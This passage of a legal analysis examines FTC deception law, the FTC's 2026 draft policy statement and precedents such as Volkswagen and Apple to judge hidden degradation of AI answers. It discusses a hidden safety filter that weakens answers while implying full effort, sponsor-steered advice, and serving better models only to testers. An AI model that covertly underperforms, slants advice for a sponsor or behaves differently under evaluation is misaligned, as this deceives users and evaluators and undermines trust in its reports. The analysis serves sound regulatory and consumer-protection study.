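The FTC is more reluctant to bring deception cases about cheap, frequently purchased products that buyers can easily evaluate, since sellers who cheat on them lose repeat customers. Sayyed thinks many AI services fit this description because users compare them side by side and testers benchmark them publicly, though he accepts that some answers are harder to judge than others. The contract-review assistant fits it poorly because a subscriber has little chance of noticing one or two extra mistakes a month, and public benchmarks would not reveal what one operator does to its prompts.

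### Good motives and fine print

The FTC does not have to prove that a seller intended to deceive. Sayyed, who criticizes much of the 2026 proposal, agrees with the agency that motive is irrelevant. A company can't defend a misleading practice by showing that it had reputational, political, legal or safety reasons for steering its answers. A safety motive might still persuade the FTC not to bring a case, and it might influence what consumers expect, since most people probably know that AI assistants refuse some requests. But that expectation doesn't help a company that disguises a refusal as an honest attempt.

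Disclosure is a better defense, but consumers have to notice and understand it. The FTC looks at the net impression that an advertisement or transaction leaves, and accurate text in a less prominent place may not correct a misleading one. Kraft eventually added a footnote stating that a slice had 70% of the calcium in five ounces of milk, but an administrative judge found it confusing and inconspicuous. In a case against the Giant Food supermarket chain, the agency agreed that very few readers would read the fine print. Even a seller who reveals the truth before the customer pays may already have broken the law if a deceptive claim brought the customer in.

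Fine print can be enough for a minor qualification. When Litton advertised a survey of repair technicians, the FTC accepted a small-type note that the technicians serviced "Litton and one other brand", because that fact had limited relevance. It rejected a small-type note that the survey covered only agencies authorized by Litton, because that fact undermined the headline. The more a fact changes an ad's main message, the more prominently the company has to disclose it.

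A passage on page 13 of a 319-page system card could not be enough to inform most subscribers. They choose a model from a menu, and nothing in the app directs them to the card. Goldman called the passage "buried", and a court would probably agree.

Anthropic has a better argument about the few organizations it expected the safeguard to affect, because they presumably build AI models and their staff read system cards, as the quick backlash suggests. If the FTC judged the disclosure by what that audience knows, the card might have corrected a general belief that Fable 5 always did its best. But researchers could not have used the card to identify which answers to distrust.

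### The four cases

Case D, in which the operator rewrites prompts to favor a sponsor, is the FTC's strongest, even though the assistant may be as accurate as before. The operator would argue that it made no false statement, that the sponsor's legal insurance may be a sensible purchase, and that advice has no single correct answer. Sayyed similarly urges the agency not to treat the viewpoint or persuasiveness of advice as true or false. But under the 1983 statement, even an opinion is deceptive if it misrepresents its basis. The assistant appears to recommend insurance because of what is in the subscriber's contract, but the sponsor's payment is part of the reason. Dickinson (2025), in *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*, notes that the FTC already requires influencers to disclose when a brand has paid them. The FTC (2016) also applies the deception test to advertisements that look like something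 else. Materiality is easy to show, because sponsors pay for influence they believe works. The weakest premise is that subscribers take the suggestion for independent advice. If the app were full of obvious promotions, the agency might need a survey to prove that they do.

In Case A, the operator names the right model but shortens the prompts. A person who uploads a lease to a contract-review assistant assumes that it has reviewed the lease. If the operator deleted a third of the text first, the product's description is misleading, and the FTC would hardly need a survey to establish that. Even Sayyed, who wants the agency to limit itself to verifiable matters such as whether a system consulted the sources it identified, would presumably accept this case. The operator would reply that it never advertised an accuracy figure and that every AI product selects what text the model sees.

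The outcome depends on what the operator cut. If it removed only repetitive instructions, subscribers had no beliefs about them that the cut could make false. The FTC would then have to argue that 82% accuracy makes the assistant unfit for its purpose, which is difficult when one answer in ten was already wrong.

Subscribers lose just as much in Case C, where the developer cuts computation for everyone, but the FTC has a weaker case. The developer's only message to them may be the model's name on the operator's website. The developer would argue that a name is not a promise of any particular amount of computing, and that customers benefit when it makes its service more efficient. The claim that the name implies a stable level of quality is the weakest part of the FTC's case. Published test scores, a higher price than for lesser models or a survey of subscribers would strengthen that claim.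 A drop from 90% to 82% would also help the FTC, since it is much harder to pass off as routine tuning than a drop of half a point. The operator repeated the name in good faith, but good faith is no defense, so in principle the FTC could pursue it as well.

Case B, the hidden safety filter, is the hardest. It affects 600 requests out of 2 million, and the developer would cite *International Harvester*, in which a rare defect did not make the product unfit, but the comparison isn't quite fair. If each of the 600 requests came from a different person, the filter would affect 0.6% of subscribers every month, more than 600 times the injury rate for the tractors over four decades. The tractors also sprayed fuel by accident, whereas the developer in Case B designed the filter to give worse answers.

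The FTC's best argument is that an assistant's answer, given without any warning, implies a real attempt, which is false in all 600 cases. Anthropic's own constitution for Claude recognizes this idea, since it prohibits the model from giving a deliberately weak answer while implying that it is doing its best. The argument's weakest premise is that a court would treat every answer as a separate claim to the consumer. The cases cited above mostly concern how companies describe and sell their products. If the court looked only at the sale, the FTC would probably have to argue unfairness instead, where the developer's safety reasons would count.

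### Getting money back

Even a clear win for the FTC may not produce refunds. *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021) concerned a $1.27 billion award against Scott Tucker, whose companies had made payday loans on deceptive terms. The FTC had gone straight to federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to seek a "permanent injunction". The Supreme Court held unanimously that an injunction governs future conduct and does not include repayment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), Section 13(b) had been the agency's main way to get money for first-time violations.

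The FTC can still ask a court to order a company to stop. To get money for a practice that no specific FTC rule covers, it generally must first obtain a final cease-and-desist order through its own administrative process. It can then ask a court to compensate consumers under Section 19, or seek civil penalties if the company violates the order. Section 19 also requires proof that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Motive is irrelevant to whether a practice was deceptive, but it could matter to this requirement. The developer in Case B, which sincerely wanted to prevent harm, would have a better argument against paying than the operator in Case D.

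State consumer protection laws fill part of the gap. Dickinson says they prohibit material misrepresentations that are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, which is close to the FTC's own test. The AMG decision concerned only the FTC's powers and did not affect state remedies. State attorneys general can sue, often for penalties as well as refunds, and in most states consumers can too.

A single subscriber would rarely find it worthwhile to sue. In Cases A and C, the assistant gives about 9% fewer correct answers, and 9% of a $30 subscription is roughly $2.70 a month. Across 100,000 subscribers, that is about $270,000 a month, or more than $3 million a year, which is enough to interest class action lawyers. Some states also set a minimum award. A consumer who wins under New York's deceptive practices statute can recover $50 even if the actual loss was smaller.

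Coverage varies by state. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act protects people who buy for personal, family or household purposes, so a freelance engineer who uses the assistant for work might not qualify. The Texas statute also covers businesses, unless they have assets of $25 million or more. Many subscription contracts require customers to use private arbitration and give up class actions, which can make a claim for $2.70 a month impractical. Those clauses do not bind a state attorney general, who is not a party to the contract.

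## The FTC's 2026 proposal on hidden steering of AI answers

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed to treat some hidden changes to AI answers as deceptive. Its five-page draft in the Federal Register, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applies to companies that market AI systems. In a policy statement, an agency explains how it interprets a law and when it expects to sue. Such a statement creates no new legal duties, and the FTC could bring a case on the same theory without one.

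The draft grew out of a dispute over state AI laws rather than complaints about weakened answers. On December 11, 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its deception rules override state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy think tank, put the deadline at March 11 and urged the FTC to ask for public comment before issuing anything. The agency voted 2-0 in July to request comments. In the FTC's (2026) announcement, Chairman Andrew Ferguson asked businesses and consumers about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

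The comment period closed on July 31, and no final version had appeared by early December 2026. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks regulation around the world, lists the proposal as still in consultation.

### How the FTC gets from marketing to deception

The FTC quotes marketing and other public material from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and concludes that the AI industry has promised, explicitly or implicitly, to aim for the "best output possible given technological and resource constraints". It argues that consumers believe this and usually act on the answers without checking them, so a company that secretly steers its system toward aims that users did not choose and would not expect is likely to mislead them. The FTC's main example is a developer that trains a model to distort answers to factual questions to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices".

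*Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) quotes a passage in which the FTC lists profit and shaping public opinion as motives that would not excuse deception. The FTC takes no position on whether the same conduct would also be unfair.

Some conduct falls outside the theory. The FTC accepts that AI systems usually pursue several aims at once and that consumers often expect this. It also excludes hallucinations, the false statements models produce because of technical limits, although a company that understates how often they happen may still deceive people. According to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026), the agency does not object to companies blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks.

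The draft allows a company to steer its answers if it tells users, a point that BCLP (2026), another law firm, stresses. The further a practice departs from what users expect, the more "persistent and prominent" the disclosure has to be, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) advises financial companies to display theirs prominently. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026), reads the draft to mean that even a clear notice may not be enough if the company shows it once and later advertising obscures it. The notice that Anthropic now displays when another model takes over from Fable 5 would probably meet the draft's disclosure standard.

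### Whether companies promised the best answer

The FTC's argument is easiest to attack where it attributes one promise to a whole industry. Sayyed, a former director of the FTC's policy planning office, objects that the agency assembled the promise from different companies' marketing instead of examining each company's claims separately. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital rights groups that filed a joint comment, point out that the quoted lines promise different things. xAI sells Grok as "truth-seeking" and "unfiltered", while Anthropic sells Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". Customers who choose between the two based on these descriptions would expect different behavior from each.

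Szóka and colleagues add that sellers have long made grand claims about knowledge. In 1910 the Encyclopaedia Britannica offered readers the "sum of human knowledge", and the Encyclopedia Americana later promised to be free of political and religious bias. The FTC sued encyclopedia publishers over their sales practices, but never over whether their articles were impartial.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) compared the marketing with the companies' warnings. OpenAI has written that accuracy will never reach 100%. The terms for Claude, Grok and DeepSeek all warn that answers may be wrong, and Anthropic tells users not to rely on answers without independently confirming them. ICLE doubts that general claims about accuracy could mislead a reasonable person given such specific disclaimers.

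These warnings are a good response to someone who complains about a hallucination, but a poor one to someone whose assistant a company has deliberately weakened, because they describe unintended errors. A subscriber who has read that mistakes are possible will probably blame the technology for a bad answer, which makes a hidden change harder to notice.

The FTC had little evidence about consumers. Szóka and colleagues traced its 90% figure for unchecked answers to a Forbes article about an Anthropic report, which found that 8.7% of users checked important facts and claims in their conversations with Claude. That figure presumably misses anyone who checked outside the app. The FTC cited no survey of what people believe about how companies design these systems. It also had little evidence that ideological steering occurs. Sayyed notes that it relied on a single news story about remarks by an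 Anthropic employee, and suggests that the agency first use its power to demand information from companies.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supports the proposal and offers better evidence of reliance than the FTC did. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites Pew surveys that found about half of US adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024. Pew also found that people who saw an AI summary in their search results clicked on its cited sources only 1% of the time. In another study, participants rated text by AI and by humans as about equally trustworthy. This evidence shows that few people check an answer's sources, so they depend on the company to disclose any tampering. It doesn't prove that consumers think AI companies have promised them the best possible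 answer.

FDD calls the draft "an important step" but wants the FTC to also require companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on the state media of hostile governments. It compares this to the disclosures the FTC already expects from paid endorsers. But much of what FDD describes is propaganda that foreign governments publish so that models will absorb it. In those cases the AI company has not deliberately altered anything, so the problem needs a different remedy from hidden steering.

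### What an accurate answer would be

The three digital rights groups argue that a language model has no neutral version for a company to depart from. Initial training produces a program that continues text in patterns it has learned. To make it useful, the developer has to train it further to answer questions and hold a conversation, often by collecting people's judgments about which replies they prefer. The developer makes choices at every step. An answer can get a particular fact wrong, but the groups think it makes no more sense to call a whole model accurate than to call a search engine's ranking accurate. The law firm ZwillGen takes a similar view in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026).

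An adjustment can also make a system more accurate. Writing for the Digital Chamber, an industry group, Beaudet gives the example of facial recognition, which needs extra tuning before it works equally well on Black and white faces. The ACLU's *AI Policy Statement; Matter No. P264200* (2026) describes a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Neither example fits the FTC's picture of a truthful model that fairness rules then distort.

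Accuracy has even less meaning for advice and creative work. Sayyed mentions questions about a marriage and requests for a persuasive essay, which could have many good answers. He would therefore limit the FTC to claims it can verify.

These objections are strong against judging how a developer trains a model, but weaker when a company changes a product it already sells, because the earlier version can serve as the baseline. An operator that shortens prompts can run the same leases through its software with and without the text it removes and count the correct answers. The FTC could compare 90% accuracy with 82% without deciding what a neutral model would look like. An essay or a poem has no score to compare, but the FTC could still establish that the company altered the user's instructions.

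### Why safety limits get an exemption

In a footnote, the FTC exempts refusals to produce material that is "clearly and unequivocally not protected by the First Amendment", because it says reasonable consumers would not expect an assistant to produce such material. It also exempts limits that companies impose for cybersecurity.

Sayyed thinks these exemptions may be sensible policy but do not follow from deception law. He argues that an undisclosed safety limit steers users away from their goals just as an undisclosed commitment to equity does. He wants the FTC to treat both alike unless it has evidence that consumers expect one and not the other. The ACLU uses the FTC's reasoning for the exemptions to argue that a company does not deceive consumers by preventing its AI system from discriminating in hiring or lending, because such discrimination is illegal conduct, not protected speech,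 and consumers would not expect it.

The FTC could defend part of the distinction, since a survey might well find that people expect safety limits. But that expectation would excuse only refusals that users can recognize.

If the footnote covers hidden limits as well as visible ones, whether a company had to tell its users would, oddly, depend on the subject of their question, although the deception would be the same. A developer could secretly weaken answers about hacking because the purpose is cybersecurity. Anthropic's hidden safeguard for Fable 5 would not qualify, because it affected help with building AI models, which is neither unprotected speech nor, in most cases, a cybersecurity matter.

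### Free speech and the design of models

Nearly every critic of the proposal cites *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about Texas and Florida laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts. The Court explained that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that the government may not "un-bias" the result. ICLE argues that AI developers exercise the same kind of editorial judgment when they choose training material and set rules for answers, and that users have their own right to receive those answers. The three digital rights groups imagine the FTC telling newspapers that any paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editorial practices or carry a prominent disclaimer, which they think nobody would accept as consumer protection.

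Sayyed is more cautious, because the Supreme Court did not decide in *Moody* how the First Amendment applies to AI. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised that question in a separate opinion and left it open. The ACLU also distinguishes AI that produces text or art from AI that screens tenants or job applicants, and it regards the screening as conduct that governments can regulate.

The FTC used to avoid this kind of dispute. In 2004 petitioners asked it to investigate Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced". Chairman Timothy Muris declined because the agency could not assess the complaint without evaluating the news itself. But in February 2026, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the agency warned Apple News that its selection of stories could deceive users. Cato considers that warning and the AI proposal versions of the same argument. Both depend on the FTC's judgment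 of what an unbiased selection or answer would have been.

Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. A case involving Agora Financial, the publisher of a book about reversing diabetes, suggests how far that argument would extend. A federal court declined to rule on the book's medical advice but let the FTC challenge two advertising claims: that the program had nothing to do with changing one's diet, when part of it dealt only with diet, and that science had proved it worked in 28 days.

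When an AI company advertises one model and secretly serves another, its claim is more like Agora's advertising than Agora's book. The FTC could prove the claim false without checking any answers for bias. It would also have a strong case if an assistant steered customers toward a sponsor without telling them. Szóka and colleagues, who think most of the proposal is unconstitutional, accept that product advice shaped by a hidden financial interest may be deceptive, as the FTC has long held for undisclosed ads in search results. They also argue that the agency has no authority over speech without an economic motive. If they are right, the FTC has built its proposal around the examples hardest to defend in court, and a company that weakens answers to save money would have less constitutional protection than one that slants them for political reasons.

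The disclosure requirement has also drawn objections. The government can require a business to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its product, but critics say that forcing a company to announce that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy would compel a confession rather than a statement of fact. The three groups suggest requiring developers to publish their system prompts instead, since these already exist and publishing them would not require developers to judge their merits. In a 2026 study the groups cite, 89% of participants favored some transparency of this kind. An earlier executive order on federal purchases of AI also lets vendors disclose a system prompt to show which ideological judgments they have built in.

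Publishing the prompt would expose an instruction to favor a sponsor, but not a quantized model or a steering vector, which leave the prompt unchanged. The company would have to tell users about those changes directly. A notice that a different model answered, or that the app read only part of a lease, should be factual enough to satisfy the courts.

### Colorado and the claim to override state law

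The executive order asked for an explanation of preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. The FTC used Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as its example. In the agency's view, the act pressured companies to change truthful answers to avoid disparate impact, meaning results that fall harder on a protected group, even unintentionally. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that Colorado had already replaced the act. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC argues that the new version raises similar concerns because AI companies could be liable when their customers use a product in ways that discriminate.

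The FTC claims that obeying a state law is no defense to deception, and even critics such as Sayyed agree. It also claims, more ambitiously, that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers is invalid. That may be true, but ICLE could find no state AI law that requires this. ICLE compares the proposal with *PLIVA v. Mensing*, in which generic drug makers could not obey both state law, which required them to change their labels, and federal law, which barred them from doing so on their own. An AI company, however, can follow Colorado's rules and tell its users that it does, and Sayyed notes that the FTC itself offers disclosure as a way to avoid liability.

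Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC could fall back on the argument that state laws push companies toward adjustments that are hard to disclose fully. That would show only that compliance is difficult, and courts are generally reluctant to find that federal law has displaced state consumer protection without saying so. A policy statement would also carry little weight with courts because it lacks the force of law. Congress could override the states directly, but attempts to pass a moratorium on state AI laws have failed, as *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) recounts.

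EPIC also observes that most AI laws in states such as Utah, New York and California require companies to tell people when they are using AI. Such requirements can hardly conflict with a ban on deception. The FTC's theory also poses little threat to the general state consumer statutes under which subscribers can seek refunds, because Congress has let them operate alongside Section 5 for decades.

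### How far the proposal reaches beyond ideology

The FTC's examples are about politics, but its wording is broader. A company that cuts costs is pursuing an aim its users did not set, and the passage about motive mentions profit. If a final statement kept that language, hidden cost-cutting and commercial steering would both be open to challenge.

The draft itself gives cost-cutting companies one defense. The promise the FTC describes is the best output possible "given technological and resource constraints". The developer in Case C, which cuts computation for everyone, would argue that computing power is the most obvious resource constraint. This is persuasive if demand has exceeded the developer's supply of chips. It is less so if the developer has enough chips and wants a higher profit margin, since almost any cost saving would then count as a constraint and the promise would mean very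 little. The FTC would need to clarify which meaning it intends. The operator in Case C might also be at legal risk, even though it knew nothing about the cut. Arnold & Porter warns that businesses building on someone else's model could face enforcement even though they can't control many of its features.

In Case A, the operator chooses to shorten the prompts, which weakens a defense based on scarce resources. It might instead blame the extra mistakes on hallucination, because a model that hasn't seen a clause may invent one. About 200,000 of the 360,000 wrong answers a month would have happened anyway, and the exemption for technical limits fits those. The other 160,000 or so result from the operator's decision. No one could tell which group a particular wrong answer belongs to, but the FTC would only have to show that the total rose when the operator began shortening prompts.

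Case D is the clearest because the operator is paid to add a hidden aim, the aim affects the answer, and the subscriber would not expect it. The operator could avoid liability by labeling the recommendation as sponsored each time it appears, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

Case B depends on what the safety filter targets. If it targets hacking, the cybersecurity exemption may protect the developer even though users never learn about the weakened answers. If it targets something else, the developer would have to show that consumers expect secret limits. Sayyed wants the FTC to widen its safe harbor for safety training and refusals, but only where a company's behavior is consistent with policies it has disclosed, and the developer in Case B has disclosed none. The freelance engineer whose contract mentions chip designs has asked for nothing dangerous, and would have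 a good claim to be told that the answer was weakened.

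## Precedents: products secretly slowed, altered or downgraded

Long before the FTC drafted its policy statement on AI, US and European regulators acted against hidden changes in other industries. Phone carriers slowed data plans they had sold as unlimited, and Apple slowed phones that people already owned. Volkswagen built cars that ran cleanly only during emissions tests, and Lenovo sold laptops with software that put advertisements into other companies' web pages. All the American cases settled, so no court decided whether the conduct was deceptive, and the settlements bind only the parties.

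| Company | Hidden change | What customers expected | Legal theory | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Slowed the mobile data of heavier users | "Unlimited" data | Deception and unfairness under Section 5 | $60 million |
| TracFone | Slowed or cut off mobile data | "Unlimited" data | Deception under Section 5 | $40 million |
| Apple | Slowed iPhones with worn batteries | Updates that would not slow the phone | US state consumer laws and computer-misuse law; misleading practices in France and Italy | $113 million to US states, at least $310 million to owners, fines of €25 million and €10 million |
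| Volkswagen | Cut pollution only during tests | "Clean diesel" | Deception under Section 5 | More than $9.5 billion to buyers |
| Lenovo | Preinstalled software that intercepted web traffic and inserted ads | A laptop that left browsing alone | Deception by omission and unfairness under Section 5, and state laws | $3.5 million to US states |

### Unlimited data that slowed down

In a complaint filed in 2014, the FTC alleged that since 2011 AT&T had slowed customers on its "unlimited" smartphone data plans after they used as little as 2 gigabytes in a billing period. By October 2014 it had slowed more than 3.5 million people. Coverage Critic (2019) quotes further allegations that speeds often fell by 80 to 90% and that AT&T had throttled these customers more than 25 million times, or about seven times each on average. AT&T's own focus groups had strongly objected to the idea of throttling.

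AT&T first argued that the FTC had no power over it, because the FTC Act exempts common carriers such as telephone companies. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2018, and AT&T settled in 2019 for $60 million, about $17 for each throttled customer. The settlement required AT&T to disclose any material limit on speed or data prominently, but did not ban throttling. The FTC specified that disclosures in fine print or behind hyperlinks would not meet this requirement.

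TracFone, the largest prepaid carrier in the US, did much the same with plans costing about $45 a month. The FTC (2015) alleged that it generally slowed customers' data after one to three gigabytes and suspended it at four or five. Some customers also lost calls and texts. The FTC said there was no technical reason for the limits, such as a congested network. Internal documents showed that TracFone wanted to "reduce the high costs" of the data it had promised. When it began to disclose the throttling in 2013, it often did so in very small print or on the back of packages.

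Case C is the closest of the four test cases to this conduct, because the developer cuts the computation behind a service and keeps selling it under the same name. TracFone's internal documents are especially relevant because a developer in Case C would probably cite, as a defense, the resource constraints that the FTC's 2026 draft allows for. If its internal documents were about margins and not a shortage of chips, that defense would look much like a carrier blaming congestion that did not exist.

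The comparison is weaker in other respects. "Unlimited" is an express promise that any cap makes false, while a model's name commits the developer to far less. Download speed is also easy to measure, and customers notice at once when a video stops loading, whereas a subscriber in Case C would hardly notice the extra mistakes. The carriers cut speeds by more than half, which leaves little doubt that customers would care. An AI company that sold an "unlimited" plan and quietly moved heavy users to a smaller model would be much closer to AT&T than the developer in Case C is.

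The FTC sued both carriers in federal court, a route to refunds that the Supreme Court's *AMG* decision has since largely closed.

### Phones that Apple slowed after the sale

A worn lithium-ion battery may fail to supply enough power when a phone's processor is working hard, causing the phone to shut off. Apple responded in January 2017 with an update, iOS 10.2.1, that limited the processor's peak speed in several iPhone models with worn batteries. It told owners that the update reduced unexpected shutdowns, but not that it did so by slowing the phone. In December 2017 Apple extended the feature to the iPhone 7. The same month, after an outside developer published speed tests suggesting that Apple was slowing phones, the company confirmed the practice. It soon apologized and cut the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29.

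In November 2020 Apple agreed to pay $113 million to 33 states and the District of Columbia, whose attorneys general had accused it of concealing iPhone battery problems. They argued that owners would blame the phone's age and buy a new one, when a cheap replacement battery would have fixed it. Apple also had to give clearer information about battery health and performance. A separate class settlement was worth between $310 million and $500 million, depending on the number of claims, and owners received about $92 each in early 2024. Apple admitted no wrongdoing in either settlement.

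European regulators acted on similar facts. Italy's competition authority fined Apple €10 million in 2018. Half of the fine was for pushing owners to install updates without warning them that these would seriously reduce performance, and half was for telling them too little about how batteries age. In 2020 France's consumer protection agency announced that Apple had accepted a €25 million fine for a misleading commercial practice by omission. Owners generally could not go back to the earlier software, so they had to live with a slow phone, replace the battery or buy another phone.

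The Apple case is a better guide to AI than the carriers' cases in one respect, because Apple never advertised that its phones would stay equally fast for years, and the authorities objected to its silence. Apple also had a respectable motive, since a slow phone is more useful than one that turns itself off, but the authorities objected anyway. The developer in Case B, which had safety reasons, would be in a similar position.

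Apple's update also affected what owners did next, since many would have bought a replacement battery had they known about it. A subscriber in Case A who knew that the operator was shortening prompts could paste the missing clause into a new request. In Case C, the subscriber could switch to another assistant but could not restore the lost computing power.

But an iPhone belongs to its owner and the update stayed on it, so the class plaintiffs could use a federal computer-misuse law, on the theory that Apple had damaged their phones without permission. A developer that weakens a hosted model changes only its own computers. Subscribers also pay by the month and can leave, so each loses a few dollars at a time, while the iPhone owners had already spent hundreds. Anyone with a benchmarking app could check that the iPhones kept slowing down under load, but a hidden filter in Case B might weaken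 one answer out of several thousand and then disappear.

### Cars that recognized a test

Volkswagen advertised its diesel cars in the US as "clean". The cars' software detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls up fully during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

The FTC sued Volkswagen in 2016 over its marketing of more than 550,000 cars. It challenged claims that the cars had low emissions, were environmentally friendly, met legal standards and would hold their resale value. Volkswagen settled. Under court orders that also resolved other claims, it bought back cars, ended leases and compensated owners. By July 2020, the FTC reported that buyers had received more than $9.5 billion, or roughly $17,000 per car.

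None of the four test cases includes this trick, but the developer in Case C could easily add it by running the full model for testing organizations' accounts and the cheaper configuration for everyone else. Its published scores, though accurate for the model tested, would then be false for the one customers use. In a milder case in April 2025, Meta reached second place on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, with a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. The public release was a different version. Meta had labeled the entry "experimental", but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer.

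Much of the pressure on Volkswagen came from environmental law. The cars broke binding pollution limits, so the company could not legally have sold them even with honest advertisements, and buyers were left with cars they could not easily resell. No US law sets a minimum accuracy for an AI contract-review assistant. The FTC's case against Volkswagen is a closer precedent for AI because it rested on the advertising. The agency compared Volkswagen's claims about the cars with how they ran on the road, and it could likewise compare a developer's test scores with the performance of the model customers use.

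An innocent explanation is also unlikely in the Volkswagen case, because engineers wrote code to make the cars behave differently under inspection. AI developers often have ordinary reasons to run several versions of a model at once, such as trials of a new feature, so an investigator who found that testers got a better version would still have to find out why.

### Software between the user and the web

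In August 2014 Lenovo began selling laptops in the US with a program called VisualDiscovery, made by Superfish. When the user's cursor passed over a product on a shopping site, the program showed pop-up ads for similar products from Superfish's retail partners. To do this on encrypted sites, it placed itself between the browser and the website and replaced the site's security certificate with its own. The program used the same easily guessed password on every laptop, which exposed users to attackers.

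The FTC and 32 state attorneys general settled with Lenovo in September 2017. The FTC charged the company with deceptively failing to disclose that a preinstalled program would intercept users' communications with every website and send browsing data to Superfish. It also charged that installing the program without adequate notice or consent and the poor security were both unfair practices. Lenovo paid $3.5 million to the states and nothing to the FTC. The FTC's order required Lenovo to get consent before preinstalling similar software and to run a security program, with outside audits, for 20 years. Lenovo and Superfish paid a further $8.3 million to settle a class action by buyers.

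The Lenovo case is the closest precedent for Case D, in which the operator rewrites prompts so that answers favor a sponsor. Lenovo and the operator both stand between the user and the source of the content, and both let a third party's commercial interest change what the user sees. The laptop itself worked, as the contract-review assistant does. VisualDiscovery also had a sort of disclosure in a window that appeared once, when the user first visited a shopping site. The window described the program as a way to find similar products and did not mention the interception.

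The commissioners disagreed about the ads. Terrell McSweeny wanted the FTC to also charge Lenovo over how the software altered users' web browsing. Maureen Ohlhausen, the acting chairman, applied the rule about pure omissions and replied that the ads may have irritated people but did not make the software unfit for use, so failing to disclose them was not deceptive. If a future commission reasoned as she did, an operator that only added a sponsor's plug to otherwise accurate answers would have a defense.

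The defense seems weaker for an AI assistant than for a laptop. A pop-up looks like an ad, and users could ignore it or remove the program. In Case D the sponsor's message is in the assistant's own words, within the advice the subscriber paid for, so the subscriber has no reason to discount it. The FTC's case also rested mainly on the intercepted communications and the security hole, not the ads. An operator can rewrite prompts without creating either problem, and the agency would then have to build its case on the bias alone.

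### Claude Max and the meaning of "20x"

By the summer of 2026, subscribers had begun bringing similar claims against AI companies. Karl Kahn filed a proposed class action against Anthropic in federal court in San Francisco on June 14. Anthropic sold a Pro plan for $17 to $20 a month and two Max plans, for $100 and $200, advertised as offering five times and twenty times more usage than Pro. Kahn alleged in *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) that the Max plans actually provided about 3.5 times and six to eight times Pro's usage.

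The lawyers took the figures from emails Anthropic sent its subscribers in July 2025 about new weekly limits. Each email covered only the recipient's own plan, so no subscriber could compare the plans from a single email, but the lawyers had all three. Pro users could expect 40 to 80 hours a week with Claude Sonnet 4, users of the $100 Max plan 140 to 280, and users of the $200 Max plan 240 to 480. Twenty times the Pro allowance would have been 800 to 1,600 hours. Anthropic also advertised a 50% saving on the $200 plan, which cost twice as much as the $100 plan but provided only about 1.7 times the hours.

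Anthropic replied that the subscribers were ignoring what it had actually promised, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. Max users did get five or twenty times more usage in each five-hour session, but their weekly limits were not five or twenty times higher, so the claim was false over a month.

On November 6, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse allowed the central claims to go forward. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion to Dismiss*, Tse reasoned that because customers pay monthly, they could reasonably expect the multiplier to apply to a month. Under California's test, a significant portion of consumers acting reasonably must be likely to be misled, and judges rarely reject such claims this early. Tse had to accept the facts the plaintiffs alleged as true at this stage, and Anthropic can still contest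 them.

Anthropic's sales page had an asterisk after "more usage", but the explanation that the multiplier applied per session was "located two hyperlinks away", Tse wrote, as quoted in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026). The AT&T settlement contained a similar rule about hyperlinks. By this reasoning, Anthropic's system-card notice about the hidden Fable 5 safeguard would hardly be a better disclosure.

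Kahn and a second plaintiff, Solomon Smith, sued under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, False Advertising Law and Unfair Competition Law. They also claimed negligent misrepresentation, breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that California reads into contracts. According to Constantin, who relied on a Courthouse News report, the negligent misrepresentation and contract claims survived. Tse dismissed the claims under the False Advertising Law and the Unfair Competition Law, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them.

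Smith's claim under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act also survived. Tse rejected Anthropic's argument that a Claude subscription is neither a "good" nor a "service", which would have put AI subscriptions outside the statute. He dismissed Kahn's claim because Kahn had not shown in enough detail that he used Claude for personal rather than commercial purposes.

The plaintiffs had two advantages that subscribers in the test cases might lack. Anthropic's consumer terms send disputes to the courts in San Francisco, not to private arbitration, so a class action was possible. The plaintiffs also had a specific number to enforce, whereas the operator in Cases A and C never advertised a figure such as 90% accuracy. Without one, it is harder for subscribers to show what their monthly payment was supposed to buy.

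Tse rejected the claim that Anthropic acted unfairly when it tightened usage limits partway through billing periods. This part of the ruling is relevant to hidden alteration because it concerns a service that got worse after the customer had paid. Tate (2026), in *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms*, reported a new class action in September over the advertising of Anthropic's top plan.

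### Two suits about weaker answers

Kahn's suit concerns how much customers could use Claude, not how good the answers were. Two other complaints come closer to output degradation.

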